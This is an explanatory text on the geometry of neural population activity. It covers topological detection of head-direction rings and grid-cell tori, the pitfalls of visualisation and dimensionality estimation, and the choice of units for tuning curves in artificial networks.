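These counts can rule out some shapes, but different shapes can have the same counts. For example, a sphere with two separate loops attached has the same counts as a torus. The counts can also depend on the choice of prime, because the software calculates with whole numbers modulo a prime. With the prime 2, a Klein bottle (a closed surface with only one side) has the same counts as a torus. Gardner and colleagues used 47, which gives the two shapes different counts.

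The analyst must also decide how long a bar has to be to count as a real feature. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021), in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, sorted the bars by length, found the largest gap between consecutive lengths and accepted every bar above it. This rule always accepts at least one bar, even when the data are pure noise.

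Gardner and colleagues instead compared their bars with bars from shuffled data. They shifted each cell's firing record in time by its own random amount, moving whatever ran off the end back to the beginning. This preserves each cell's firing rate and rhythm but destroys its timing relative to the other cells. They shuffled the data 1,000 times, repeating the preprocessing and the hole count each time and recording the longest bar in each dimension. A bar in the real data that is longer than all 1,000 recorded bars in its dimension has a probability below 0.001 under the shuffle.

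The shuffle tests against a rather weak alternative, that the cells fire independently. A long bar that passes the test shows that coordinated firing produced a hole, but the coordination could have many causes, including the shape of the maze. Gardner and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic because statisticians haven't settled how to test barcodes.

### From holes to angles

Cohomology gives more than a count. For each loop it supplies a number $\alpha_{ab}$ for every edge between two points $a$ and $b$. These numbers add up to zero around any filled triangle, but to one around the hole. On the ring of twelve points, $\alpha$ can be 1 on a single edge and 0 on the other eleven. This records that the ring goes round once, but it crams the whole turn into one step. To spread the turn out, the analyst gives each point a position $f$, measured in fractions of a turn, and chooses the positions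 that minimise

$$\sum_{ab}\bigl(f(b)-f(a)+\alpha_{ab}\bigr)^2.$$

If only neighbouring points are joined, the minimum gives each step a twelfth of a turn, or 30°, which is correct.

Uneven sampling can distort the result badly. Suppose the circle is divided into twelve equal steps and the animal seldom faced one direction, so only one edge crosses that step while ten cross each of the others. Stretching the single edge adds little to the sum, so minimizing the sum widens that step to 171° and shrinks each of the others to 17°. Rybakken and colleagues found this kind of distortion in their mouse data and corrected it by giving more weight to edges that many of the shortest routes around the hole use.

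A torus needs two angles, one for each loop. For both rings and tori, only the points kept after thinning receive coordinates directly, and the analyst has to extend these to the rest of the recording. Rybakken and colleagues gave each remaining moment the angle of the nearest kept point. Gardner and colleagues worked out where on the torus each cell tended to fire, then averaged those locations for each moment, weighted by how active each cell was.

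The final step computes tuning curves in the same way as the first ones for head direction cells, but with the recovered angle instead of the measured one. The recovered angle's zero point and the direction in which it increases are arbitrary, so it must be rotated and perhaps reflected before it can be compared with the real head direction.

### The head direction ring

Rybakken and colleagues applied this procedure to 30- to 40-minute recordings from seven mice. The electrodes were in the anterodorsal thalamic nucleus and the postsubiculum, two areas rich in head direction cells. The longest bar in the loop dimension yielded an angle that closely followed the mouse's head direction, which the analysis had not used. In some mice the bar did not stand out clearly from the noise, although Rybakken and colleagues note that the angle can be meaningful even then.

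In one mouse, the recovered angle predicted the cells' firing better than the tracked head direction did. The two differed in 90 episodes that averaged two seconds each, about three minutes in total. The mouse's internal sense of direction may have drifted in these episodes, but random drift would not explain why the deviations also depended on where the mouse was in the box. Rybakken and colleagues suggest that the surroundings may have distorted the representation, that the cells may follow something close to head direction, such as gaze, or that the camera may have caused part of the deviation. The comparison also favored the recovered angle, because it was computed from the same spikes that it was then used to predict.

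They next subtracted the firing that the angle explained and searched the remainder. They found no further loops, but one principal component still exceeded its shuffled range and correlated with running speed. A barcode can miss a variable like speed, however strongly the cells encode it, because speed runs from slow to fast without closing on itself and so traces a line, which has no hole.

Once a barcode has revealed a ring, another way to obtain the angle is to fit a smooth closed curve through the points and measure distance along it. In mice, the resulting angle also matches the head direction, so equal turns of the head take up roughly equal lengths of the curve.

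Sleep is a stronger test than waking, because the sleeping animal gets no information about direction from its surroundings. In REM sleep, cells in the thalamic nucleus still trace almost the same ring. In slow-wave sleep, their overall firing rate rises and falls, so the ring shrinks towards the silent state and grows again. The points then fill out a cone, and a barcode of all the cells shows no long loop. Hermansen and colleagues nevertheless recovered a ring from one mouse in slow-wave sleep after grouping the cells by their correlations, smoothing over half a second and keeping three principal components. It isn't clear which of these changes mattered most.

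### The grid cell torus

Gardner and colleagues recorded grid cells in rats foraging in a square box 1.5 m wide. In all six modules, the barcode showed the four long bars of a torus, one for its single connected piece, two for its loops and one for its cavity. Each was longer than any corresponding bar in the 1,000 shuffles. The two recovered angles corresponded to directions 60° apart on the floor, as expected from the hexagonal lattice of grid cell firing.

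On its own, the result in the box adds little to what single grid cells had already shown. As Kang and colleagues explain, the cells of a module share one lattice, so the population vector repeats whenever the animal moves by one lattice step. This divides the floor into identical rhombic tiles. Leaving a tile on one side is equivalent to entering it on the opposite side, and a rhombus with opposite sides glued together is a torus. Gardner and colleagues selected cells with a shared lattice, so the population activity had to form a torus if the cells' firing fields covered the tile. Recordings in other conditions are more informative.

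One such condition was a raised, wheel-shaped track with two arms crossing at the centre, which distorted the grid cells' regular pattern. The track encloses four holes, so a simple map of it would have produced four loops and no cavity. The barcodes again showed a torus, and each cell kept roughly the same position on it. Gardner and colleagues measured the distance between a cell's preferred positions on the torus in the box and on the track, treating each coordinate as an angle, which makes the largest possible distance about 255°. The mean distance was 31.5°, compared with 135.8° after they shuffled the cells' identities. It fell to 16° when they used the same set of coordinates for both environments, which suggests that part of the 31.5° came from aligning two separately computed tori.

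Gardner and colleagues also tested whether position on the torus or physical position better predicted a cell's firing. A spike carried more information about torus position than about physical position in five of six modules in the box and four of six on the track. In a statistical model tested on held-out data, torus position predicted firing better in five of six modules in both environments. These comparisons avoid the circularity in the mouse analysis. The researchers left out each cell when computing the torus position used to predict its firing, took the torus coordinates from the other environment, and added noise to those coordinates to match the error in tracking the rat.

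The result is good evidence that grid cells follow an internal estimate of position that can differ from the animal's true location. It is weaker evidence that the torus is the better description in every respect, because the torus position comes from the activity of other neurons at the same moment. It can therefore reflect influences that affect the whole module at once and that a camera tracking the animal would miss.

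The torus appeared in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep. Cells again kept roughly their waking positions on it, shifting by an average of 31.5° in REM and 29.8° in slow-wave sleep. Continuous attractor networks, models in which recurrent connections hold the activity in place, predict this persistence.

The S1 module, with 72 cells, showed no torus in either stage of sleep, and Gardner and colleagues suspect that it had too few cells. The R1 module had 111 cells but lost its torus in slow-wave sleep. They then sorted the grid cells by the timing of their spikes during waking, and found one class that fired in bursts. R1's 69 bursting cells, analysed alone, did show a torus in slow-wave sleep. The other classes had blurred it in the full module. In R1 and S1, a class of cells whose firing followed the brain's theta rhythm formed a ring that matched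 head direction. The sorting didn't use the sleep recordings, which makes the result more credible, but the search for a cleaner subgroup began only after the full module had shown no torus.

### Too few cells, mixed cells and uneven sampling

The true shape is known in a simulation, so simulations can be used to test how much data the method needs. Kang and colleagues simulated cells along 1,000 seconds of a real rat's path through a round enclosure 1.8 m wide. They counted a run as a success if the largest gap in the barcode separated exactly two loops from the rest. About 20 ideal grid cells were enough with at least 100 seconds of data.

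Spikes are noisier than ideal rates, and a standard measure of this noise is the Fano factor, the variance of a cell's spike count divided by its mean. For values typical of the mammalian cortex, about 0.5 to 1.5, reliable recovery took about 80 cells. Kang and colleagues caution that real recordings may need many more. But 80 is not a firm threshold, since the smallest module in the rats, with 65 cells, showed a torus even in sleep.

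Recording more cells does not always make the torus recoverable. If the lattice spacing is larger than the enclosure, the animal never covers a whole tile, and the torus stays incomplete however many cells the experimenter records. Recovery also fails if the cells' firing fields are too irregular, because each additional cell then adds more irregularity than shared structure.

When Kang and colleagues replaced single grid cells with weighted sums of many cells from the same module, the method found the torus about as often as before, even though the sums' firing maps no longer looked like grids. Adding unrelated cells interfered more, but the method still found the torus as long as there were fewer than twice as many unrelated cells as grid cells. When they combined grid cells with head direction cells, the method found the expected 3-torus only if neither group dominated. Otherwise the barcode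 showed only the larger group's shape. A population that produces a clean ring or torus may therefore encode other variables too.

Two grid modules together should form a torus with four circular coordinates. In simulations, Kang and colleagues could not detect this torus until they shrank both lattices to a quarter of their size, because the animal must visit every combination of positions in the two modules' tiles to fill out the shape, and an ordinary enclosure contains too few tiles for that.

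The opposite error is to mistake the layout of the task for the structure of the brain. Nakai, Kitanishi and Mizuseki (2024), in *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus*, recorded rats in a T-shaped maze whose return paths made it a figure eight. The population activity in both brain areas also looked like a figure eight, and the barcodes showed two to three loops on average. Because the rats could only be on the paths, cells that encode position would produce the loops regardless of the circuit's internal structure. Recording the same cells in an open box or during sleep can help show whether the loops come from the maze or the circuit.

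However, restricted behaviour does not always restrict neural activity. Hermansen and colleagues analysed grid cells in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed. The mice could run only along a line, yet the barcode showed a full torus. A straight path that crosses the lattice at an angle wraps around the torus repeatedly and can eventually cover it. In one mouse also recorded in an open box, the cells kept the same positions on the torus in both settings.

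### Why a picture is not a proof

Papers on neural manifolds often show a three-dimensional plot in which the ring or torus is clearly visible. Isomap, UMAP and CEBRA are common methods for making these plots, and each has built-in assumptions about the shape.

Isomap links each point to its neighbours and measures the distance between any two points as the length of the shortest chain of links. It then looks for positions in ordinary flat space whose straight-line distances match. This works well for a rolled-up sheet, which Isomap can unroll. No positions in flat space reproduce the distances along a ring or a torus, so the plot distorts them. A few false links between distant parts of the manifold can also distort the whole layout. Kang and colleagues adapted Isomap to look for the torus and succeeded with an artificial square lattice, but failed with the triangular lattice that real grid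 cells have.

Nakai and colleagues used Isomap to reduce their data to three dimensions before computing the barcodes, although they had estimated that activity in the subiculum, one of their two areas, had about five. The barcodes therefore describe the shape of the reduced data, and the reduction could have created some of its loops.

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) rescales distances in each neighbourhood and then treats the points as evenly spread over the manifold. It links each point strongly to its nearest neighbours, then moves the points around in two or three dimensions until the links there resemble the original ones. Neighbours tend to stay together, but distances between far-apart regions of the plot mean little. The result depends on the starting positions and on settings such as the number of neighbours, which Gardner and colleagues set to 5,000 for their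 picture of the torus, instead of the usual default of 15. They based their claim on the barcode, which they computed from a network of neighbour links like the one UMAP builds before it flattens the data.

UMAP can also place points directly on the surface of a torus. Kang and colleagues tried this with simulated grid cells, and the resulting coordinates matched the real lattice poorly. Such a plot would show a torus for any data, because the analyst chooses the surface in advance.

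CEBRA trains a neural network to place certain pairs of samples close together and others far apart. The close pairs may be moments that follow one another in time, or moments with similar behaviour. Pairing by time assumes that activity changes gradually. When pairing by behaviour, the analyst chooses which states count as alike, so a tidy ring of head directions may come largely from the labels. With cosine distance, all the outputs lie on a sphere, and in three dimensions a torus cannot fit on the sphere's surface.

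Hermansen and colleagues ran UMAP and CEBRA on 483 grid cells from one of Gardner and colleagues' rats, and neither gave a recognisable shape. They then grouped the cells by their correlations and selected the largest group, which had 75 cells. The plots still showed no clear shape, but the barcode contained three long bars, each representing a loop. The angle from one loop followed the rat's head direction, and the angles from the other two followed the axes of the grid. These cells were tuned to both direction and position, for which the expected shape is a 3-torus.

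A 3-torus does not fit into three-dimensional space without crossing itself, so no plot could have shown it faithfully. Hermansen and colleagues computed the barcode in eight dimensions, where this problem does not arise. They counted only pieces and loops, because detecting cavities would have required more cells and far more computation. The evidence for a 3-torus is therefore the three loops, their match with the rat's behaviour, and the example cells, each of which fired in a single region of the recovered space.

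## Estimating how many dimensions brain activity has

Persistent cohomology can recognise a ring or a torus, but the activity in many brain areas has no obvious loops to count. Researchers then usually turn to the simpler problem of estimating how many dimensions the activity has. Published estimates range from two to more than a thousand, partly because some methods estimate linear dimension and others intrinsic dimension, and partly because every estimate depends on noise, the number of recorded neurons and the animal's task.

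### Estimates from variance

The most common estimate is the linear dimension, with a threshold usually between 80% and 99% of the variance. The participation ratio avoids the choice of a threshold. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along the $i$-th component, it is

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

The participation ratio equals 1 when one component holds all the variance and $N$ when $N$ components share it equally. For variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1 it is $8^2/(16+4+1+1)=64/22$, or about 2.9, while the linear dimension at 95% is four. Adding ten weak components with a variance of 0.1 each, as noise might, raises the participation ratio only to 3.7 but raises the linear dimension at 95% to ten. Weak components have little effect on the participation ratio, whether they carry noise or signal.

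The participation ratio also doesn't measure intrinsic dimension. The ring of Gaussian tuning curves with $\sigma=0.075$ has an intrinsic dimension of one but a participation ratio of 5.3. The participation ratio can also be lower than the intrinsic dimension. Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, trained recurrent networks to respond in the direction of a stimulus. The activity formed a cone, with time along its axis and the response angle around it, so two coordinates describe it. The participation ratio could be close to 1 because most of the variance was along the axis.

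Parallel analysis keeps only the principal components that explain more variance than expected by chance. It repeatedly shuffles each neuron's recording separately and reruns the analysis, then uses the 95th percentile of the resulting variances as the cutoff.

Cross-validated PCA estimates how much of the variance the stimulus causes. The experimenter shows each of $S$ stimuli twice and finds the components $u_k$ from the first set of responses, $y_1$. With the mean subtracted, the variance due to the stimulus is approximately

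$$\hat\lambda_k=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left(u_k^\top y_1(s)\right)\left(u_k^\top y_2(s)\right).$$

Noise that differs between the two presentations tends to average out when the two sets of responses are multiplied together. Along a fixed direction with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 9, each set of responses has a variance of 10, but the product of the two sets averages 1. The method still estimates a linear dimension, so it removes noise but doesn't correct for curvature.

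### Estimates from neighbours

A manifold's intrinsic dimension determines how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If the points lie on a line, doubling the radius of a small ball doubles the number of points inside it. On a surface the number quadruples, and on a $D$-dimensional manifold it is multiplied by $2^D$. The correlation dimension is the exponent $D$ measured over all pairs of points.

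The two-nearest-neighbours method needs only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its closest and second-closest neighbours. If points are spread evenly at that scale, the share of points for which $r_2/r_1$ exceeds $m$ is $m^{-D}$. The second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter of those on a surface and one in 64 in six dimensions. For $P$ points, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

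$$\hat D=\frac{P}{\sum_i\ln(r_{i,2}/r_{i,1})}.$$

The Levina–Bickel estimator applies the same idea to more neighbours. Curvature has little effect on either method, since a small enough patch of a smooth manifold is nearly flat.

Both need a lot of data, however. Altan, Solla and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, cite a requirement of about $10^{D/2}$ samples to estimate a correlation dimension of $D$, which is a thousand samples for six dimensions and ten billion for twenty. Noise is also a problem, because it spreads points in every direction and can account for most of the distance between close neighbours. For the cone in Fadanni and colleagues' network, the two-nearest-neighbours estimate fell from 7.03 to 2.05 after they thinned the points, which made the distances between neighbours large compared with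 the noise.

### Tests on simulated recordings

Altan and colleagues tested the estimators on simulated recordings of known dimension. They drew independent signals from firing rates in a monkey's primary motor cortex and mixed them into 96 channels. In some simulations, they also passed each channel through a steep exponential function, which curves the manifold without changing its intrinsic dimension.

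With six signals, no noise and no curvature, every estimator was accurate. When the manifold was curved, the linear methods' errors reached more than 400%. Fadanni and colleagues later ran several estimators on the same kind of curved, noise-free data.

| True dimension | Parallel analysis | Levina–Bickel | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
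| 10 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 20 | 26.0 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 29.3 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

If a neighbour method gives an estimate of 12, the true number of dimensions could therefore be 12, 20 or more. Researchers often treat linear estimates as upper bounds, but the last row shows that these can also be too low.

Noise with only 1% of the signal's power raised the neighbour-based estimates on curved data by about 200%, so a six-dimensional manifold appeared to have about eighteen dimensions. Altan and colleagues tried two ways of removing the noise. For flat manifolds, rebuilding the data from the leading principal components restored the correct estimate. For curved ones, they trained a pair of autoencoders, each of which compressed half the channels, and penalised any difference between the two compressed versions. This preserves signals shared by both halves and removes most of the noise in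 single channels. At the highest noise level, 20% of the signal's power, the estimates were still about twice the true value.

They recommend starting with parallel analysis, then removing noise with both principal components and autoencoders. If the autoencoders reconstruct the recording clearly better, the manifold is probably curved and a neighbour method is appropriate. In three real recordings from motor cortex, autoencoders captured 59% to 62% of the variance and principal components 51% to 56%, which suggests mild curvature. About six dimensions seemed right for these recordings.

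Fadanni and colleagues propose an estimator for higher-dimensional data. It takes neighbourhoods of many sizes, scales the points in each to lie on a sphere, and finds the dimension of the sphere that best fits all the distances between them. It rejects a neighbourhood if the centre of mass lies well away from the points, which is a sign of curvature. On Altan and colleagues' curved data, the estimates were roughly right up to 20 dimensions, but the estimate was only about 17 when the true number was 40.

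### Motor cortex and spatial circuits

Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025) argue in *A neural manifold view of the brain* that low dimension reflects something real about neural circuits. They define a neural manifold as the set of collective states that a population of neurons can reach, given the constraints of its connections and the animal's behaviour. They think these manifolds explain why recordings from many regions, behaviours and species show low-dimensional structure.

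In motor cortex, the standard example, tens of millions of neurons control at most a few hundred muscles, so many of these neurons must vary together. Linear methods typically find about ten dimensions during simple, well-practised movements. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* (Gallego, Perich and colleagues, 2018) compared several wrist and reach-to-grasp tasks in monkeys. The main patterns of covariation were largely the same across tasks, although single neurons and muscles behaved differently. This is consistent with the circuit constraining the patterns, but the tasks all involved skilled use of the same limb, so they don't show how much the patterns would change in freer behaviour.

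The clearest examples of low intrinsic dimension come from spatial circuits, such as the head direction ring, which has one dimension, and the grid cell torus, which has two. Estimates are higher where the population mixes several variables. Using the correlation dimension, Nakai and colleagues estimated five dimensions for the subiculum and about three for hippocampal area CA1. Position along the maze's paths accounts for one dimension in each area, and the rest could come from other variables, noise or both.

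A manifold with few dimensions can still be curved. Fortunato and colleagues reported in 2023 that manifolds in the motor cortex of monkeys, mice and humans, and in the striatum of mice, are curved. The curvature was more evident in complex tasks that required more varied activity. A linear method can therefore look adequate in a simple task but overestimate the number of dimensions in a complex one.

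### Simple tasks and smooth signals

A simple task limits the dimension that an experimenter can observe, whatever the brain is capable of. Peiran Gao, Surya Ganguli and colleagues developed this argument in 2017. Neural activity changes smoothly, so population vectors from nearby moments are similar. If a trial lasts 600 milliseconds and activity takes 150 milliseconds to change substantially, the trial has room for only about four unrelated patterns. Suppose the animal also reaches in every direction around a circle, and activity changes substantially every 90°. That allows four patterns for direction and about 16 combinations in all. In general, the limit grows roughly as

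$$\prod_k\frac{L_k}{\ell_k},$$

where $L_k$ is the range of the $k$-th task variable and $\ell_k$ is the change in it that alters the activity substantially. Gao and colleagues call this quantity, with its constant factors, the neuronal task complexity. Recording more neurons cannot raise the participation ratio above it.

If the measured dimension is close to the limit, the experiment needs a richer task. If it is far below, something other than smoothness is restricting the activity, perhaps the circuit's connections. In Fadanni and colleagues' trained networks, the limit was generally much higher than the intrinsic dimension, so it is a poor guide to how many variables a population encodes.

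*Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* applies a simpler version to walking. Each gait cycle lasted 942 milliseconds, and the researchers smoothed the firing rates with a filter 128 milliseconds wide. Dividing the cycle's length by the filter's width gives a ceiling of 7.4 dimensions, well above the measured two to four. Halving the filter's width barely changed the measurements. The ceiling accounts only for the researchers' smoothing, and it would be lower if the neurons' firing itself changed slowly.

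Smoothness can also create the appearance of shared structure. Suppose a large population of neurons has no coordination at all, and the firing rate of each drifts up and down in its own random walk. After subtracting each neuron's mean over time, principal component analysis finds smooth cosine waves with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on. Their variances fall as $1,\tfrac14,\tfrac19,\dots$, so the first two components hold 61% and 15% of the variance. The participation ratio is

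$$\frac{(\pi^2/6)^2}{\pi^4/90}=2.5,$$

however many neurons there are. A plot of the first two components shows a neat arc, which a reader could easily take for a trajectory that the neurons follow together.

In 2023, Maxwell Shinn called such waves "phantom oscillations" and showed that they arise when signals are smooth, or when the same signal appears with different delays, even if nothing in the data oscillates. The cause is much the same as in the Fourier derivation for tuning curves. Here the covariance between two time points depends mainly on how far apart they are.

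Shinn showed that ordinary cross-validation doesn't detect these waves. Parallel analysis is no safer, because shuffling individual time points destroys each neuron's smoothness along with any coordination between neurons. Gardner and colleagues used a better control, shifting each neuron's whole recording in time by a different amount, which preserves the smoothness. If the shifted data give the same arc and a similar dimension, neither is evidence of a shared manifold.

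### Natural images and the power law

Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, used a much richer set of stimuli. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of awake mice while showing them 2,800 natural images, each twice for half a second. Using cross-validated PCA, they found that the variance due to the images in the $n$th principal component fell approximately as $1/n$. This pattern persisted after they removed the natural images' own power-law spectrum, so that spectrum didn't explain the result.

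When the spectrum declines this slowly, the dimension depends heavily on the measure. For a spectrum of exactly $1/n$ that stops after 2,800 components, the linear dimension at 95% is about 1,830 and the participation ratio is 44. Extending the spectrum to 28,000 components raises the linear dimension to about 16,300 and the participation ratio to 71.

Stringer and colleagues also proved that the variance can't fall much more slowly if the code is to stay smooth. The Fourier coordinates of the ring show why. A wave with $p$ cycles and variance $\lambda_p$ contributes an amount proportional to $p^2\lambda_p$ to the squared speed of the point along the manifold. If $\lambda_p$ falls as $p^{-\alpha}$, the sum of these contributions is finite only when $\alpha>3$. For $d$ stimulus variables, the number of waves with frequencies up to $p$ grows as $p^d$, so the $n$-th component has a frequency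 of about $n^{1/d}$. The squared speed is then proportional to

$$\sum_n n^{2/d}\,n^{-\alpha},$$

which is finite only when

$$\alpha>1+\frac2d.$$

If the exponent were below this bound, tiny changes in the stimulus would dominate the response. Natural images vary in so many ways that $d$ is large and the bound is close to 1, and the measured exponent was also about 1. The code for natural images therefore seemed to be nearly as high-dimensional as a smooth code can be.

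The theory also predicts a faster decline for simpler stimuli. Stringer and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.49 for images restricted to eight dimensions (the theory's lower bound is 1.25), 1.65 for four dimensions (bound 1.5) and 3.51 for gratings that varied only in direction (bound 3). These results support the theory more strongly than the single exponent for natural images, because each could have contradicted it.

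The exact $1/n$ law is less certain. Dean Pospisil and Jonathan Pillow re-estimated the spectrum in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* and found that two exponents described it better than one. Variance fell faster across the later components than Stringer and colleagues had estimated, so the early components hold more of it. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports an exponent close to one in monkeys too, but it used only 166 neurons and notes that the estimate may not have converged.

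### Recording more neurons

*Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* (Manley, Demas and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. The number of dimensions grew with the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. Half the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. The remaining dimensions had no immediate link to behaviour, and their activity patterns were fine-grained and spread across the cortex. Alipasha Vaziri, who led the work, suggests in Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions* that earlier estimates may have been low because researchers recorded too few neurons.

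How much this matters depends on the measure. If all neurons have the same variance, and the root-mean-square correlation between pairs is $\rho$, the participation ratio is

$$PR=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho^2}.$$

For $\rho=0.1$, the participation ratio is 9 with ten neurons, 50 with a hundred and 91 with a thousand, and it never exceeds 100. In small recordings, it therefore grows almost linearly with the number of neurons. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found linear growth in the taste cortex of rats, faster between trials than during responses to a stimulus. Even when the participation ratio levels off, the activity may have many more weak dimensions.

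Identifying the strongest shared patterns takes far fewer neurons. Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016), in *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, concluded from monkey visual cortex and simulated networks that tens of neurons are enough. This is compatible with Manley and colleagues' finding of a few strong dimensions and many weak ones.

### Linear and intrinsic disagreements

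The ten dimensions of motor cortex, the power law in visual cortex and the growth up to a million neurons all concern linear dimension, which doesn't directly give the number of variables that the population encodes. In De and Chaudhuri's model, linear dimension at first grows in proportion to the number of neurons and levels off only when there are enough neurons to cover the code. Eight broadly tuned variables can require more than 600,000 components, so a modest number of variables with curved codes could produce the growth up to a million neurons. Manley and colleagues interpret that growth as showing that the cortex has an ever-increasing number of internal variables, but the growth alone doesn't establish this.

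Fadanni and colleagues tested this possibility for visual cortex, using Stringer and colleagues' recordings from one mouse. For the 2,800 images, the linear dimension at 95% was about 1,200 and the participation ratio about 140. Using their own estimator, Fadanni and colleagues measured intrinsic dimensions of 215 and 189 in two recordings and found no significant curvature. They conclude that the responses lie on a nearly flat manifold with roughly 150 dimensions, so the high linear dimension isn't just the result of a curved code for a few variables.

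Their result for gratings is a reason for caution. The 32 gratings differed only in direction, a single circular variable, so the noise-free responses should have an intrinsic dimension of one. The same estimator gave about 12, and the two-nearest-neighbours method gave about 17. Leftover noise may have raised both estimates. The wide spacing of the stimuli is another likely cause, because if even the closest stimuli evoke very different responses, no neighbourhood is small enough to look flat. The natural images are also sparse compared with the variety they sample, so the test for curvature could miss bends between them. A denser set of images that vary smoothly along a few known dimensions would be a fairer test.

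Some disagreement would remain even with a perfect estimator. Neural activity should have a different intrinsic dimension in a monkey repeating one reach than in a mouse viewing thousands of photographs, and neither experiment shows the range of states the cortex can enter in ordinary life. Researchers also disagree about whether dimensions with little variance matter. These dimensions could carry information that other brain areas use, or reflect internal activity that has little effect on behavior. Measuring their variance can't settle this, because a downstream area could amplify a weak signal or respond little to a strong one.

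## Choosing the units whose tuning is measured in an artificial network

Tuning curves depend on the choice of axes in activity space, whereas barcodes, participation ratios and neighbour-based dimension estimates stay the same when the axes are rotated. In a brain, neurons provide the axes, since each is a separate cell with a firing rate that can't fall below zero. The coordinates of a residual stream can be negative, and a different set of coordinates could serve the network equally well. Anyone who wants to measure tuning curves in a language model therefore has to decide first what to treat as the equivalent of a neuron.

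### A rotation with two units

Suppose two units respond to a variable $x$ that runs from 0 to 6. Unit A has a Gaussian tuning curve with a peak of 10 at $x=2$, unit B has the same curve centred on $x=4$, and both have a width of $\sigma=1$. Turning the axes by 45° gives two new coordinates:

$$U=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2},\qquad V=\frac{B-A}{\sqrt2}$$

| $x$ | A | B | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
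| 1 | 6.1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | −4.2 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 8.0 | −6.1 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

U has one broad peak at $x=3$, a value that neither A nor B prefers. V has a trough at 2 and a peak at 4, and half its values are negative, so it could not be a firing rate. Both tuning curves have changed, but the manifold has the same shape because the distance between every pair of points is unchanged. The points for $x=2$ and $x=4$, for example, are 12.2 apart in either set of coordinates. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) illustrates the same effect with three neurons and points out that most popular measures of similarity between networks ignore rotations and so cannot detect it.

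In a brain, U and V would be an analyst's re-description of cells that remain A and B. In a network, the rotation can be real. If one layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and the next multiplies the result by $W_2$, an engineer can insert any rotation $Q$ between them and undo it in the next step:

$$W_2Q^\top QW_1x=W_2W_1x$$

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains that the output is identical. Every coordinate in between, however, has a new tuning curve. Nearly the same change works in the residual stream. If we rotate everything that the layers add to it and apply the reverse rotation wherever a layer reads from it, the model produces the same text. Most transformers need small adjustments for this to be exact, because their normalisation steps act on individual coordinates.

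The trick fails when the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It doesn't change A or B, which are never negative, but it changes V's value at $x=2$ from −6.1 to 0, which halves the distance between the points for $x=2$ and $x=4$. No later rotation can restore that distance. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a set of axes a privileged basis when the architecture makes their directions special, and uses "neuron" only for such axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with the axes, but they often don't.

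Some experimental evidence suggests that the nonlinear function is responsible. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports on networks whose activation functions single out directions other than the usual unit axes. After training, the activations clustered only around those directions.

### Units, features and probe directions

Whatever the analyst chooses, its tuning curve is its average activation within bins of the variable:

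$$f_i(b)=\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{s:\,z(s)\in b}a_i(s)$$

Here $z(s)$ is the variable's value on input $s$, $n_b$ is the number of inputs whose value falls in bin $b$, and $a_i(s)$ is the activation. For a native unit, $a_i$ is one coordinate of the recorded vector. For an SAE feature it is the feature's strength, and for a probe direction $w$ it is the projection $w^\top x$. We divide by $n_b$ for the same reason we divided by time for head direction cells.

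The average can hide how often and how strongly a sparse feature is active. A feature active on a tenth of the inputs in a bin, at strength 8, has the same average as one active on all of them at strength 0.8. Plotting the share of active inputs next to the mean strength when active distinguishes them. Other variables can also confound the curve, as location might have for head direction cells. A coordinate that seems tuned to the 1960s may instead respond to a word common in titles of that decade. Computing the curve separately for songs, films and books would be a reasonable check in a dataset like Modell's.

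Tiling is usually shown as a heat map in which the units are sorted by preferred value, so that their peaks form a diagonal stripe. Pure noise gives the same stripe, because sorting lines up whichever bin happens to be highest in each curve. If a curve has ten bins that contain only sampling error, its highest bin will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. Finding each unit's preferred value on half the inputs and plotting its curve from the other half avoids this problem.

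Native units require no computation beyond recording the activations. Choosing them assumes that the network's own axes are meaningful, which is plausible after an element-wise nonlinear function and doubtful in the residual stream. A simple control is to rotate the activations at random many times, recompute the tuning curves and compare their sharpness. If the native curves are no sharper than the rotated ones, the tuning comes from the manifold, not from the units. Many native units are also polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a curve for one variable will not reveal the others.

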